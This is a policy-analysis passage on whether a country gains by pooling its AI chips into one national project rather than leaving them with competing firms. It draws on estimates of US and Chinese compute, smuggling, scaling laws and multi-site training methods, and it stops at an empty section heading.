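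Supporters of this view argue that nobody knows in advance which method will produce the best model. Five firms can try five methods, and a firm that chooses badly wastes only its own chips, whereas a mistake by a single national project ties up most of the country's. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, compares AI today with the internet in 1996 and asks what would have happened if the government had invested in Yahoo or MySpace as its champion. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the big AI companies whose politics are very different, also warns that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a nation competitive.

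Prices also move chips to the firms that can earn the most from them. Anthropic, for example, made a deal to rent Colossus from xAI without a government order. Customers can leave if a model is poor or expensive. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) describes businesses learning to use fewer tokens while open-source and Chinese developers give away models that compete with paid ones. A ministry that hands out chips for free gets none of this information. But prices reflect what customers will pay, so an advertiser may outbid a hospital for chips.

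### How much slower a merged project could afford to be

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson apply this reasoning to AI in a paper for Forethought, which considers merging all Western AGI projects or closing all but the leader. They weigh the speed gained from combining compute against more bureaucracy and less innovation, but don't estimate the size of either effect. They call the paper a rough research note, and they tentatively argue against a merger because of the danger of concentrated power, not because of lost efficiency.

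Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that rising training costs will leave room for only one developer. If the revenue from AGI were more than double the cost of training it, two developers could split the market and both cover their costs. The country would still pay for training twice, which would be worthwhile only if competition improved the technology enough to justify the extra cost.

By a rough calculation, a competing firm could catch up with a merged project in about three years if the project's methods improved at only half the normal pace. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation would give the largest American project four to five times as much compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. If the merged project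 starts with five times the firm's compute, then after three years the firm's methods are 27 times as efficient as at the start, and the merged project's are about 5 times as efficient. Multiplying the project's efficiency gain by its fivefold advantage in chips gives about 26, which is roughly level with the firm's 27.

| How much the merger slows improvement in methods | Time until a competing firm draws level |
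|---|---|
| 10% | about 15 years |
| 25% | about 6 years |
| 50% | about 3 years |
| Improvement stops | about 1.5 years |

A government that wants to win a race lasting two or three years could therefore tolerate a lot of bureaucracy, but over ten years a slowdown of about 15 percent would cancel the gain. The calculation favors the competing firm, because it assumes that the firm learns every rival's methods while the merged project learns nothing from universities or foreign laboratories. It also leaves out the possibility that the project's extra chips would help it discover methods faster.

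### A technology with many uses

People who propose a merged project often compare it to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) finds the comparison throughout American policy. A congressional advisory commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

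Chessen and Martell (2025) argue in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that the Manhattan Project had a single intended use, whereas AGI will be more like a general-purpose technology, valuable in many fields. They draw on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that a country's technological power depends mainly on how well it spreads a technology through its economy. A crash programme suits a goal that leaders can specify in advance, but hospitals, factories and ministries need different things from AI, and many will discover what they need only by using it.

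Chessen and Martell still want a large national programme, modelled on Apollo, which was public and civilian. A programme on Apollo's scale would cost about $100 billion a year today. Their programme would help small businesses adopt AI, build shared data and expand the energy supply. It would also fund technical approaches that companies neglect, because private money is heavily concentrated on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. This counts against the view that competing firms try a wide range of approaches, since a government may have to fund that range.

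The general-purpose argument is stronger for applications than for training, because a hospital and a factory can adapt the same underlying model. Hadshar and Davidson describe a compromise in which a central project would only train and safety-test models. It would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. They see a weakness in this arrangement, because the sharing would depend on government policy, which is easier to reverse than the pressure to survive against competitors. The companies would also need their own chips to serve customers.

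### Where AI's methods came from

The history of language models offers some evidence that useful ideas come from many places. Barnett catalogued 36 methods behind two prominent open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Companies developed 29 of them and academic researchers developed the other 7. The inventors worked in seven countries. DeepSeek-V3 uses 17 of the methods. DeepSeek invented 5 of these, and 11 of the other 12 came from outside China. Llama 3, in turn, uses a Chinese company's technique for representing the order of words.

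Multi-head latent attention, one of DeepSeek's methods, shows how a developer with few chips can make everyone's chips more productive. A language model stores information about all the text it has already processed, which takes up a lot of memory in a long conversation. As *DeepSeek* (2025) explains, the method compresses this information before storing it and expands it when the model needs it, so the same chip can handle longer texts or more users. DeepSeek published the method in May 2024. The experiments behind it took about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, roughly one two-thousandth of the largest training run that Dean thought OpenAI could manage that year. By February 2025 other researchers had published two ways of adding the method to existing models, both cited in *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025). It is harder to establish whether the leading American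 companies use it, because they disclose little about their designs.

These cases are stronger evidence for independent research than for leaving most chips dispersed. About half of the methods in Barnett's catalogue could have been developed on eight H100s or fewer. A state with a million H100s could pool 99 percent of them and still give 1,250 groups eight chips each. The groups would also need the freedom to pursue ideas that the main project had rejected, which depends on who makes decisions rather than on how many chips are left over.

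However, Barnett finds that the hardware used to develop new methods has roughly doubled each year. On that trend, the typical method will take about 1,000 H100s in 2028, and the same 1 percent reserve would support only ten groups. These figures understate the hardware that research needs, because they leave out failed experiments and many of the later tests at larger scale.

A few ideas also matter far more than the rest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes could account for most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and the Chinchilla rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training data. The original transformer experiments ran on one machine with eight chips, while the Chinchilla experiments took over 2,500 times as much computation. Both ideas came from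 laboratories owned by Google, which shows that a single rich owner can make major discoveries if it gives its researchers enough freedom. Both also save more compute in larger models, so the country with the largest pool may gain most from an idea, wherever it originated.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the effects of better methods and more compute across 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses a regression to separate the effects of training compute, release date and developer on each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Among frontier models, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance. Methods shared across the field had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5 over the period, but the compute used for the top models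 had grown about 5,000-fold.

Among smaller models, however, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others, and the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell by a factor of 50. Mertens and colleagues attribute these savings about equally to shared progress and to companies' own techniques. Competition therefore seems to help most with small models that a country could run in large numbers, and less with the contest to build the best model. The study covers a period when developers could increase compute very quickly. If that growth slows, as Mertens and colleagues think possible, better methods will matter more at the frontier too.

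### Central direction outside AI

Even in the Manhattan Project, the best-known success of central direction, the leaders pursued three ways of enriching uranium, two ways of producing plutonium and four bomb designs at the same time, according to research by the management scholars Lenfle and Loch quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020). The leaders also combined methods that had begun as alternatives. Thermal diffusion could enrich uranium only slightly, so they fed its output into two other processes that enriched it further. Rival companies guarding their own processes might never have found that combination.

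A merged AI project could hedge in the same way, continuing several approaches until it becomes clear which is best, as *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* describes. But hedging divides the compute that the merger brought together. If a project with 100 units splits them equally among five approaches, each gets 20, the same as if five equal firms had stayed separate. The project's remaining advantage is that it can stop the weaker attempts and give their chips to the best one.

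The Manhattan Project is also a poor test of merging successful companies, because it didn't replace a programme that already worked. In the online discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's paper, one commenter pointed out that there had been almost no Western effort to build a bomb before the project began.

The same commenter cited nuclear fusion as a failure of central direction. By this account, many fusion projects were learning quickly in the 1960s, until supporters of one large machine, the tokamak, won most of the government funding for about half a century and left too little to test other designs properly. A second commenter blamed slow progress on inadequate magnets, electronics and manufacturing, and suspected that the field had centralised because fusion was hard. A third estimated that about half of today's private fusion companies use designs other than the tokamak. If so, investors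 still see promise in the neglected designs, but nobody knows whether earlier funding would have made them work. The example illustrates the danger of choosing one design early, but it does not prove that centralisation caused the delay.

Economists have proposed a more general reason why central funders choose badly. Qian and Xu, in *Innovation and Financial Constraints Centralised and Decentralised Economies*, argue that a centralised economy struggles to stop inferior projects once it has spent money on them. It may therefore screen proposals more strictly before they start. In the model in *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* (Qian and Xu, 1998), this screening rejects some promising projects and delays innovation. This is a reason to expect the two drawbacks Hadshar and Davidson describe to occur together, though a theoretical model cannot measure how large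 they would be in AI.

Evidence from the drug industry suggests that large organisations can benefit from independent partners. Guo measured disruptive innovation by US approvals of drugs with new active ingredients, and found that pharmaceutical companies with more research alliances with small independent firms invented more of these drugs. This is a correlation, and the best companies may simply attract the most partners. A comparable arrangement in AI would be a large owner of chips that supplies several independent laboratories, which is closer to a cloud company than to a national project.

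### What competing firms waste

Supporters of pooling can reply that competing firms waste chips by duplicating each other's work. In country A, the five firms have 20 units each. If each firm uses 40 percent of its compute for training runs, as Dean estimated for OpenAI in 2024, together they use 40 units to train five sets of models. A single project could train one set with 8 units and free the other 32.

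The models that come out of this duplicated work do resemble one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The models learn from much of the same public text, which could explain the similarity, so their developers may still be trying different methods. But a customer or government using models from five companies gets less variety than it might expect.

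If a state has two AI developers, one can take over when the other makes a serious technical mistake, and competition between them restrains prices. A fifth developer with a similar model adds much less of either benefit. The waste from duplication is therefore a stronger reason to have fewer developers than to have only one.

Secrecy is harder to defend from the state's point of view. If one firm discovers how to halve the compute for a task and hides the method, its rivals use twice as many chips as they need for that task. They may also repeat its failed experiments. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a frontier company may be able to keep its innovations from the rest of the industry, and the differences that Mertens and colleagues found between developers suggest that some advantages stay inside companies. But firms pay for research partly because they hope to keep the advantage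 it gives them.

A government could require firms to publish their methods, but foreign competitors would read them too, just as DeepSeek built on work from outside China. A merged project could share its methods among all the country's leading researchers while keeping them from foreign competitors, as long as its security held. It would have this advantage because the researchers were on one staff, even if they worked at several sites.

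Many chips also select advertisements and recommend videos. Advertising pays for a lot of AI hardware, and Google, one of the largest owners of AI chips, earns most of its revenue from it. A government racing to build the best model would regard much of this use as waste, since persuading someone to buy one brand of shoes instead of another adds little to national strength. If it took over such a company's chips, it would gain capacity immediately but could lose some of the income that would have paid for the next generation of chips.

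Some chips help engineers write software or doctors read scans, and the state would want most of that work done no matter who owned the chips.

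## How concentrated AI chips already are in each country

China can match the United States by pooling its chips only if it has enough of them, and how many is enough depends on how much compute the best-equipped American developer uses. Neither country publishes these numbers. The most detailed estimates come from Epoch AI, which derives them from company accounts, customs records, satellite images and electrical power data.

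### Owners, renters and users

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of these were running if buyers take three months to install new chips, or 12 million if they take six.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's 20 million AI chips, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google had about 5 million, a quarter of the total. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the five American companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

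Epoch AI's estimates of who owns AI chips start from Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia reports that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre sales, and Epoch divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and each customer's capital spending. It counts the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves as theirs, and all the chips Huawei makes as China's. For Nvidia chips in China, it relies mainly on the revenue Nvidia reported from versions designed for that market.

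OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and Google DeepMind shares Google's chips with cloud customers and recommendation systems, so these figures don't show how much compute each developer uses. For OpenAI, the best evidence is the electrical capacity of its data centres, which the company says grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI uses the specifications of Nvidia's servers to estimate how many chips that capacity can power. It also divides OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16 billion by plausible rental prices and gets a similar number. The table shows the estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

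| Developer | H100-equivalents used, end of 2025 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together the five used about 6.1 million AI chips, or 38 percent of the 16 million that were probably running. OpenAI was probably the leading American project, but the estimated ranges overlap so much that DeepMind could have been ahead.

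### All of China's chips against OpenAI

Chinese companies were known to own 5 percent of the 20 million chips, or 1 million. If the Chinese government had given all of these to one project, the project would have had less than 60 percent of OpenAI's compute, and the rest of China would have had none. This comparison slightly overstates China's compute, because the 20 million includes chips not yet installed and OpenAI's 1.74 million does not.

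Other sources give China a larger share. RAND's chart shows 12 percent, and Pilz and colleagues found 15 percent. The next table applies each share to the same world total and shows how much of its stock China would have to give one project to match OpenAI.

| What the estimate counts | China's share | H100-equivalents | Part needed to match OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies are known to own | 5% | 1.0 million | more than all |
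| The same, with smuggled chips | 9% | 1.8 million | 97% |
| RAND's chart | 12% | 2.4 million | 73% |
| Chips in China and rented abroad | 14% | 2.8 million | 62% |
| Known large clusters | 15% | 3.0 million | 58% |

### Why the estimates of China's share differ

Smuggling accounts for much of the difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 of these. The rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling, which is uncertain because Epoch AI puts the detected share at anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. Adding the central estimate to the chips that China bought legally or made at home gives a total of about 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

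ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That includes 460,000 from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling, 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers and just over 1 million rented in other countries. Its figure for Chinese manufacturers is higher than Epoch AI's because it includes Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and other companies besides Huawei.

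The rented chips are the most uncertain part of the total and would be the hardest for Beijing to pool. They are in foreign data centres, often belong to foreign companies, and are subject to American rules that became stricter in November 2026. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use them for large-scale training because of long-distance delays. A reader replied that restrictions on sending Chinese users' data abroad were a more likely obstacle. Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total also falls to 1.8 million. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk takes many of its chip counts from Epoch AI.

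A companion article by ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino estimates demand instead of supply and also arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Corvino calculates that China's AI services and training need about 558,000, then assumes that 20 percent of the country's chips are working at any moment. The total depends heavily on that assumption, since it would be 1.9 million at 30 percent and 5.6 million at 10 percent.

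The 15 percent share comes from Pilz and colleagues' count of large clusters that researchers could identify in the first half of 2025, so it depends on which clusters are visible. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve estimate of 14 percent for China, but this probably comes from the same data, so it adds little independent support.

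Customs records offer a better check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. These records can reveal some smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The customs estimate runs to mid-2026 and counts chips by location, not owner, so it should not match the ownership figures exactly. But its figure for China is close to the 9 percent from adding smuggled chips to known purchases, and 9 or 10 percent is probably the best estimate of the share located in China.

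China's share of the world's AI capacity also looks larger when analysts measure it by electricity rather than computing power, as Fedasiuk warned. The Europe 2031 scenario's *Compute Forecast* (2026) puts that share at 11.5 percent in gigawatts but only about 5 percent in H100-equivalents.

### Why chip counts and exaflops mislead

Barath Harithas of CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a gap of only about three to one, though he noted that the American chips were better. Later estimates, reported by ChinaTalk from Epoch AI's data, show fewer Chinese chips in every category, and most of those chips are much weaker than an H100.

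| Chips in China | Harithas's projection | Later estimate | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 and H800 | 790,000 | 238,000 | 155,000 |
| Nvidia H20 (Harithas adds the B20) | 1.9 million | 1.5 million | 224,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 1.9 million | 1.25 million | 701,000 |
| Total | 4.6 million | 3.0 million | 1.08 million |

At the same conversion rates, even Harithas's 4.6 million chips would equal only about 1.9 million H100s, slightly more than OpenAI used. The conversion also affects his argument that China can probably already match a cluster of 100,000 top chips. 100,000 chips are about 2 percent of the number he projected for China, but 100,000 H100s equal more than 9 percent of the compute in the last column.

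The table counts each H20 as 0.15 H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk thinks an H20 may be better than an H100 at answering users' queries because it has fast memory. China's 1.5 million H20s are therefore more useful for inference than the table suggests.

China's official figures are in exaflops, or billions of billions of operations per second. A chip performs more operations per second on less precise numbers, so the meaning of these figures depends on the precision used. Epoch AI's cluster database lists large planned systems at about four times as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 32-bit.

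Harithas compared China's target of 300 exaflops for 2025 with the 2.21 million H100s he expected five American AI companies to have at the end of 2024. He assumed 4 petaflops per chip and calculated that the companies had 8,840 exaflops, about 30 times the Chinese target. But Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, notes that the target is measured in 32-bit operations, and an H100 reaches at most about half a petaflop at that precision. In 32-bit operations, the American companies would have had at most about 1,100 exaflops, less than four times the target.

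The newer official count is just as hard to interpret. China had 2,592 exaflops of AI compute at the end of September 2026, according to 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*. That equals about 2.6 million H100s if it is measured in 16-bit operations, or about 1.3 million if it is measured in 8-bit operations.

### Concentration through the market

American compute is becoming more concentrated without any government order. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. The company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. Anthropic's compute was probably growing faster than OpenAI's. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, which helped it pay for more chips.

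Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 shows how quickly chips can become more concentrated. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the site's 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of its successor, Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone equals almost half of what SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025 and more than a quarter of all the chips that Chinese companies were known to own. It adds about a quarter to what Anthropic had. Anthropic only had to outbid other customers, while a government trying to pool that many chips would have to overcome their owners' resistance.

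In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 percent of the world's compute, and their share grows by about a third each year, doubling in two and a half years and reaching about 80 percent in five. Epoch AI doesn't expect the trend to continue that far unchanged, because the two companies would run out of other people's chips to rent and could grow only as fast as manufacturers produced new ones. Rising demand had already pushed up rental prices by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026.

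The two companies also compete with each other, so their combined growth says less about the leading share than OpenAI's own growth does.

### How large a gap pooling could close

About 75 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States, according to the Washington think tank IFP. That would be 15 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. OpenAI used 12 percent of those 15 million. If only installed chips count, the American total falls to about 12 million and OpenAI's share rises to 15 percent. Both shares are lower than the 20 to 25 percent implied by Berg and Ho's estimate of what consolidation would achieve.

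A state that pools all its chips can match its rival's largest company even if the rival has more chips in total. The largest gap in total chips it can offset this way is 1 divided by that company's share of the rival's chips. That is between eight and nine to one if the share is 12 percent, and about seven to one if it is 15 percent.

If China has 5 percent of the world's compute, the United States has 15 times as much, which is far beyond either limit. If China has 9 percent, the United States has a little over eight times as much, so full pooling would barely match OpenAI on the more generous calculation and fall short on the other. China would clearly have more than OpenAI only with a share of 12 percent or more. No government is likely to pool every chip. If China pooled two thirds, the proportion the AI Futures Project imagined, the limits would fall to between about five and six to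 one, and China would need close to 15 percent of the world's compute to have a chance of matching OpenAI.

By the end of 2026, the comparison with OpenAI will probably be worse for China. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's compute to roughly quadruple again during the year, which would bring it to about 7 million H100-equivalents. IFP estimates that China can use 4.6 million in total, including about 1 million rented abroad, as reported in ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Even if China pooled all of it, it would have only about two thirds of OpenAI's compute.

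OpenAI's share of American compute would also have risen. The world's stock grew 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026, according to ixbt.com's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's research. At that rate, it would reach about 52 million by the end of the year, with 39 million in the United States. OpenAI would have 18 percent of the American total, and the largest gap that China could close by pooling all its chips would shrink to between five and six to one.

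### What Chinese companies hold

The share of China's AI chips held by its largest holder is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI groups all Chinese buyers together, and the evidence on individual companies is too patchy to rank them with confidence.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, bought Nvidia's A800s and H800s before Washington banned them in 2023, and it uses a large Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk calls the size of that cluster the biggest variable in its estimate of rented compute. Alibaba and Tencent also bought the Nvidia chips and have projects in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that all three companies have ordered Huawei processors, so even China's domestic supply is going to several competing buyers. Alibaba also has its own chip business, which has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, together equivalent to only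 about 70,000 H100s.

The AI Futures Project's estimates for 2024 imply that DeepSeek, despite its reputation, had only about one fifteenth of China's advanced chips. It has since moved its own services to Huawei hardware, and there is no reliable public estimate of its current total.

China's AI chips are also physically scattered. Officials count 52 Chinese AI computing centres with more than 10,000 chips each. One of the largest known, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is less than 5 percent of China's stock at the end of 2025 and 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Even Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

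Because its chips are dispersed, China could in theory gain a lot from pooling them. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* argues that Chinese companies would have to concentrate their chips more than any American laboratory does to make up for the chips' weakness, but that fierce competition among the companies makes this difficult.

### How fast China's supply can grow

China's stock of AI chips is growing quickly, so the number it could pool in 2028 depends mostly on chips not yet made. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are less powerful on average, so its output would amount to only 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia.

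Huawei's main obstacle to making more AI chips is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Huawei has been using up foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Chinese manufacturers cannot yet replace it. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

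Imports could increase China's compute faster than its own factories can. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that 3 million Nvidia H200s would give China more compute than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. But according to IFP, Nvidia had made only about 250,000 H200s for China before it moved production capacity to newer chips for American customers.

IFP nevertheless forecasts that the compute available to China will almost double, from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million by the end of 2027. Rented foreign chips account for 1.8 million of the increase, but the forecast predates the November rule that restricts them. The research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur expect slower growth, averaging about 50 percent a year from 2025 to 2030, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*.

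By comparison, the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that continues, China's share of the world's compute will fall even as its stock multiplies. In the Europe 2031 forecast, world growth slows sharply and China's share recovers to about 15 percent by 2031, but that share is measured in gigawatts and would be smaller in H100-equivalents.

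## What pooling adds to training

With a fixed stock of chips, the most direct gain from pooling is a larger training run. In country A, where five firms each hold 20 of the 100 units of compute, a merged project could train a model with five times as much compute as any one firm could. How much this helps depends on how quickly models improve as compute grows, which researchers have measured in some detail.

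### A year's growth in one step

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from the resources used to train it. Developers measure the error as loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next in a text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted the formula behind the Chinchilla rule:

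L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. The 1.69 is a floor that no amount of compute removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow, but each further reduction takes more compute than the last.

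By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, five times the compute cuts the removable part of the loss by about 22 percent if the developer balances model size and data in the best way. The formula gives a loss of about 1.78 for a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, Dean's figure for OpenAI's largest possible run in 2024, and about 1.76 for a run five times as large. Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in what a model can do, but the formula doesn't predict which abilities will improve. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to much smaller models, and it leaves out the later stages of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

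In May 2026 the newsletter Interconnects observed that extra research compute, purchased data and user data seemed to bring fairly small improvements. It suggested that performance may rise with the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain would require multiplying compute by the same factor again.

A fivefold increase in compute can also be measured by how long a developer would otherwise wait for it. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows four to five times a year, though it has little data on closed models after early 2025. At that rate, merging five equal firms would allow a training run 12 to 14 months earlier than one of them could manage alone.

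The lead in capability would probably be shorter, because methods improve too. Barnett cites an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. If that holds, a separate firm's effective compute would grow about 13-fold a year, and the firm would match the merged project's first model after about seven months.

A country can get this gain only once, because a project that already has all of its country's chips can grow only as fast as the national stock. If that stock tripled each year, as the world's did in 2025, a foreign competitor that started with a fifth of the project's compute and quadrupled it each year, at OpenAI's rate, would catch up in between five and six years.

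### Experiments, final runs and duplicated work

The merged project would also avoid training five versions of similar models, but the amount saved depends on how developers divide their compute between final training runs and experiments. Dean estimates that OpenAI used ten times as much compute for training runs in 2024 as for research experiments. But in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute that year, and that the final runs of the models it released accounted for a minority of this. The estimates may differ partly because they define training runs differently, since a company can train a large model and never release it.

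On Dean's split, merging A's five firms would free 32 of the country's 100 units. Suppose instead that each firm spends 12 of its 20 units on developing models, but only 2 of those 12 on final runs. Training one model instead of five would then free 8 units. Any further saving would have to come from experiments and would depend on how often the firms repeat one another's work. Together they spend 50 units on experiments, so if a quarter of that goes to duplicate work, merging would free another 12.5.

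The project cannot count the same chips twice. If it puts all the units from the five final runs into one run five times as large, it gets a better model but frees no chips. It could instead train a model of the old size and use the freed chips for more experiments or for running the model.

Experiments need much less centralisation than a final training run. Most are small jobs that can run separately on whatever cluster is free, and developers use scaling laws to predict a large model's performance from small ones. A shared scheduling platform could therefore support many experiments on scattered chips, but it would help less with the final run.

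### Joining distant sites

Most large training runs are synchronous. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on a different batch of text. It calculates how every parameter should change to reduce the error, and the groups average these changes before any group starts the next step. A slow group or link therefore delays the whole run.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, produces 2 terabytes of changes at every training step. Two sites need 40 seconds to exchange these changes over a link of 400 gigabits per second, or 1.6 seconds at 10 terabits per second. If the calculations take 20 seconds, the slower link triples the length of each step, while the faster one adds 8 percent. Developers can reduce the delay by sending some changes while the chips are still calculating others. This could eliminate the whole 1.6-second delay, but at most 20 of the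 40 seconds.

Distance matters less than bandwidth in this example. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through fibre, which is negligible beside a 20-second step. It matters much more when chips must exchange small messages many times within a step. Developers divide a model in several ways, and some of them need constant exchanges:

| How the work is divided | What the chips exchange | Suitable between distant sites? |
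|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism: each group trains on different text | Changes to the parameters, once per step | Yes, with enough bandwidth |
| Pipeline parallelism: each group holds different layers | Results passed from one layer to the next | Yes, if there is other work to do during the wait |
| Tensor parallelism: chips share the arithmetic of one layer | Partial results within every layer | No |

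Nvidia recommends the first two methods between data centres for this reason. Meta already works this way. It trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips in several, according to *ScaleAcross Explorer*, a paper from Meta and Harvard (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026). Only 11 percent of the traffic in Meta's system crosses between buildings, because the most frequent exchanges stay among neighbouring chips.

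Meta's next generation of models could need millions of chips, more than the electricity supply at one location can support, so the company is preparing to train across regions that may be over 200 kilometres apart. Li and colleagues tested this by connecting separate clusters of H100s with spools of fibre up to 500 kilometres long. They also limited the bandwidth of the links to as little as one-sixteenth of what the chips could use.

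The best arrangement under that restriction depended on the model. For a conventional model with 17 billion parameters, data parallelism between the clusters was 28 percent faster than pipeline parallelism. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, pipeline parallelism was 49 percent faster with 128 experts, because each added expert increased the volume of changes that data parallelism had to send. Settings chosen by a search program were 16 to 38 percent faster than the best existing approach.

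The Meta team's results suggest that a state could use several sites for one run if it built enough fibre between them. But Meta designs its buildings and networks to work together, while a government that took over clusters from ten companies would start with ten different designs. Long links also lose more data. Meta's losses between regions are over 20 times as high as within a building, and each loss can force chips to wait while the network resends the data.

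Sites can instead synchronise rarely. In DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. With 500 steps between exchanges, the 40-second transfer in the example adds less than a tenth of a second per step.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make training less effective. Douillard and colleagues tested this with eight groups of chips and a 150-million-parameter model. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the next word better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, while ordinary synchronous training with the same number of steps and the same compute reached 15.30. A single group that took eight times as many steps did best, at 14.72, but needed eight times as long. In 2025 Charles and colleagues at Google found that DiLoCo's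 results improved relative to ordinary training as models grew, up to 10 billion parameters.

Frontier models are at least a hundred times larger than that, and no developer has shown that the method works for them. The Meta team considered only arrangements that leave the mathematics of training unchanged, because changing it would make problems in a run harder to diagnose. A pooled project loses more from a failed run than one of five firms does, so its managers would have good reason to be equally cautious.

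### The 98 percent test

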